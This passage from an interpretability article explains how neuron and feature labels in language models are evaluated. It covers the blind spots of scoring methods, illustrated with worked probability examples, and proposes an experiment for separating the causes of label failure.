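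Neurons look even simpler when researchers study what they add to the model's activity. Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron always adds the same vector, scaled by its activation. In Part 1, they interpreted these vectors with the Jacobian lens and found that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" in texts about the password cracker John the Ripper and in texts about the author of the fourth Gospel. A label for its triggers would have to list password crackers and Gospels, while "promotes 'John'" describes its output in two words. The automatic description of when the neuron is active did not mention John. Shone and Dunlap's finding therefore doesn't show that describing only when a neuron is active is enough.

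In GPT-2 XL, single neurons were often a poor match for the concepts in their labels. Huang and colleagues trained weighted sums of neurons to detect the concept in a label. One neuron gave an F1 score of 0.60, 16 neurons with similar labels gave 0.73, and 16 random neurons from the same layer gave 0.69. Information about a concept was evidently spread over much of the layer, and the labels were little help in locating it.

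### Errors that the scores miss

Some scores can give a bad label full marks. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label predicts is wrong. OpenAI's simulation score used ten texts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five random ones. The strongest activations are all on "2000", where the label is right, so the mistake will normally show up only if a random text contains "2001". If $n$% of all texts contain it, the probability of this is

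$$1-\left(1-\frac{n}{100}\right)^5\approx 5n\%.$$

If 0.1% of texts contain "2001", the mistake has about a 0.5% chance of appearing, so the label can get a perfect score 199 times out of 200. A 95% chance of detecting the mistake would take about 3,000 random texts. If both years are equally common, the correlation over a whole corpus would be about $\sqrt{0.5\times 1}$, or 0.71, instead of 1.

A better test chooses texts that fit the label. If half of the texts contain "2000" and half "2001", a random sample of five will reveal the mistake 97% of the time. For detection, close negatives serve the same purpose, such as a text about a bus stop for the "don't stop" neuron.

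Close negatives may be rare in ordinary text, though, so a test full of them can make a useful label look bad. Scoring on a large corpus, or on the whole vocabulary for features that depend only on the current token, counts each kind of mistake in proportion to how common it is there. Zhang and colleagues used this approach and found that rules about first letters were less accurate than they had looked on balanced samples.

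Yes-or-no scores also ignore activation strength. Suppose the Titanic neuron activates 100 times at strength 10 on the ship and 400 times at strength 1 on other voyages and steam engines. The label "the Titanic" has a recall of 20%. If each activation counts in proportion to its strength, recall rises to 1,000/1,400, or 71%. The weighted figure suits someone who wants to know what the neuron mostly contributes to the model, but interpreting a weak activation requires the unweighted one.

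### An experiment to separate the causes

To find out why labels fail, researchers could compare the best descriptions they can find at different lengths and in different formats. They would choose a few hundred features at random and give people and several strong models the same evidence: strong and weak activations, close negatives and promoted tokens. Each explainer would write many labels under each of four limits: 5, 10, 20 and 40 words. The researchers would use one set of texts to select the best label at each limit and another set to score it. They would do the same with programs, limiting both their length and the functions they can call. Another group of people would study marked examples without a label, then predict activations in new texts.

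| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| A short label fits well | The usual explainer missed it |
| No short label fits, but a short program does, or people predict well from examples | English has no short wording for the pattern |
| In every format, the fit improves only slowly with length, and people cannot predict from examples | The feature has no compact pattern |

The result in the last row could also mean that the search was not good enough. To check this, the researchers could add artificial features whose labels they know. For example, they could mark every kitchen tool mentioned in a recipe and present the marks as a feature's activations. Suppose a share $p$ of real features have a good short label and the search finds such labels with probability $q$. If it finds none for a feature, the probability that one exists is

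$$\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q)+(1-p)}.$$

With $p=0.5$, this probability is 33% if the search finds half of the existing labels and 5% if it finds 95% of them. The true probability could be higher, because artificial features may be easier to label than real ones.

The researchers would also have to check the scorer, by having people use a sample of the labels to predict activations on the same texts. If people did much better than the scorer, as they might with "thus far" and "to date", the problem would be the score. For features that still had no good description, the researchers could repeat the search with other units from the same layer, such as opposite pairs or groups of latents. If those had good short labels, the problem would be the choice of unit.
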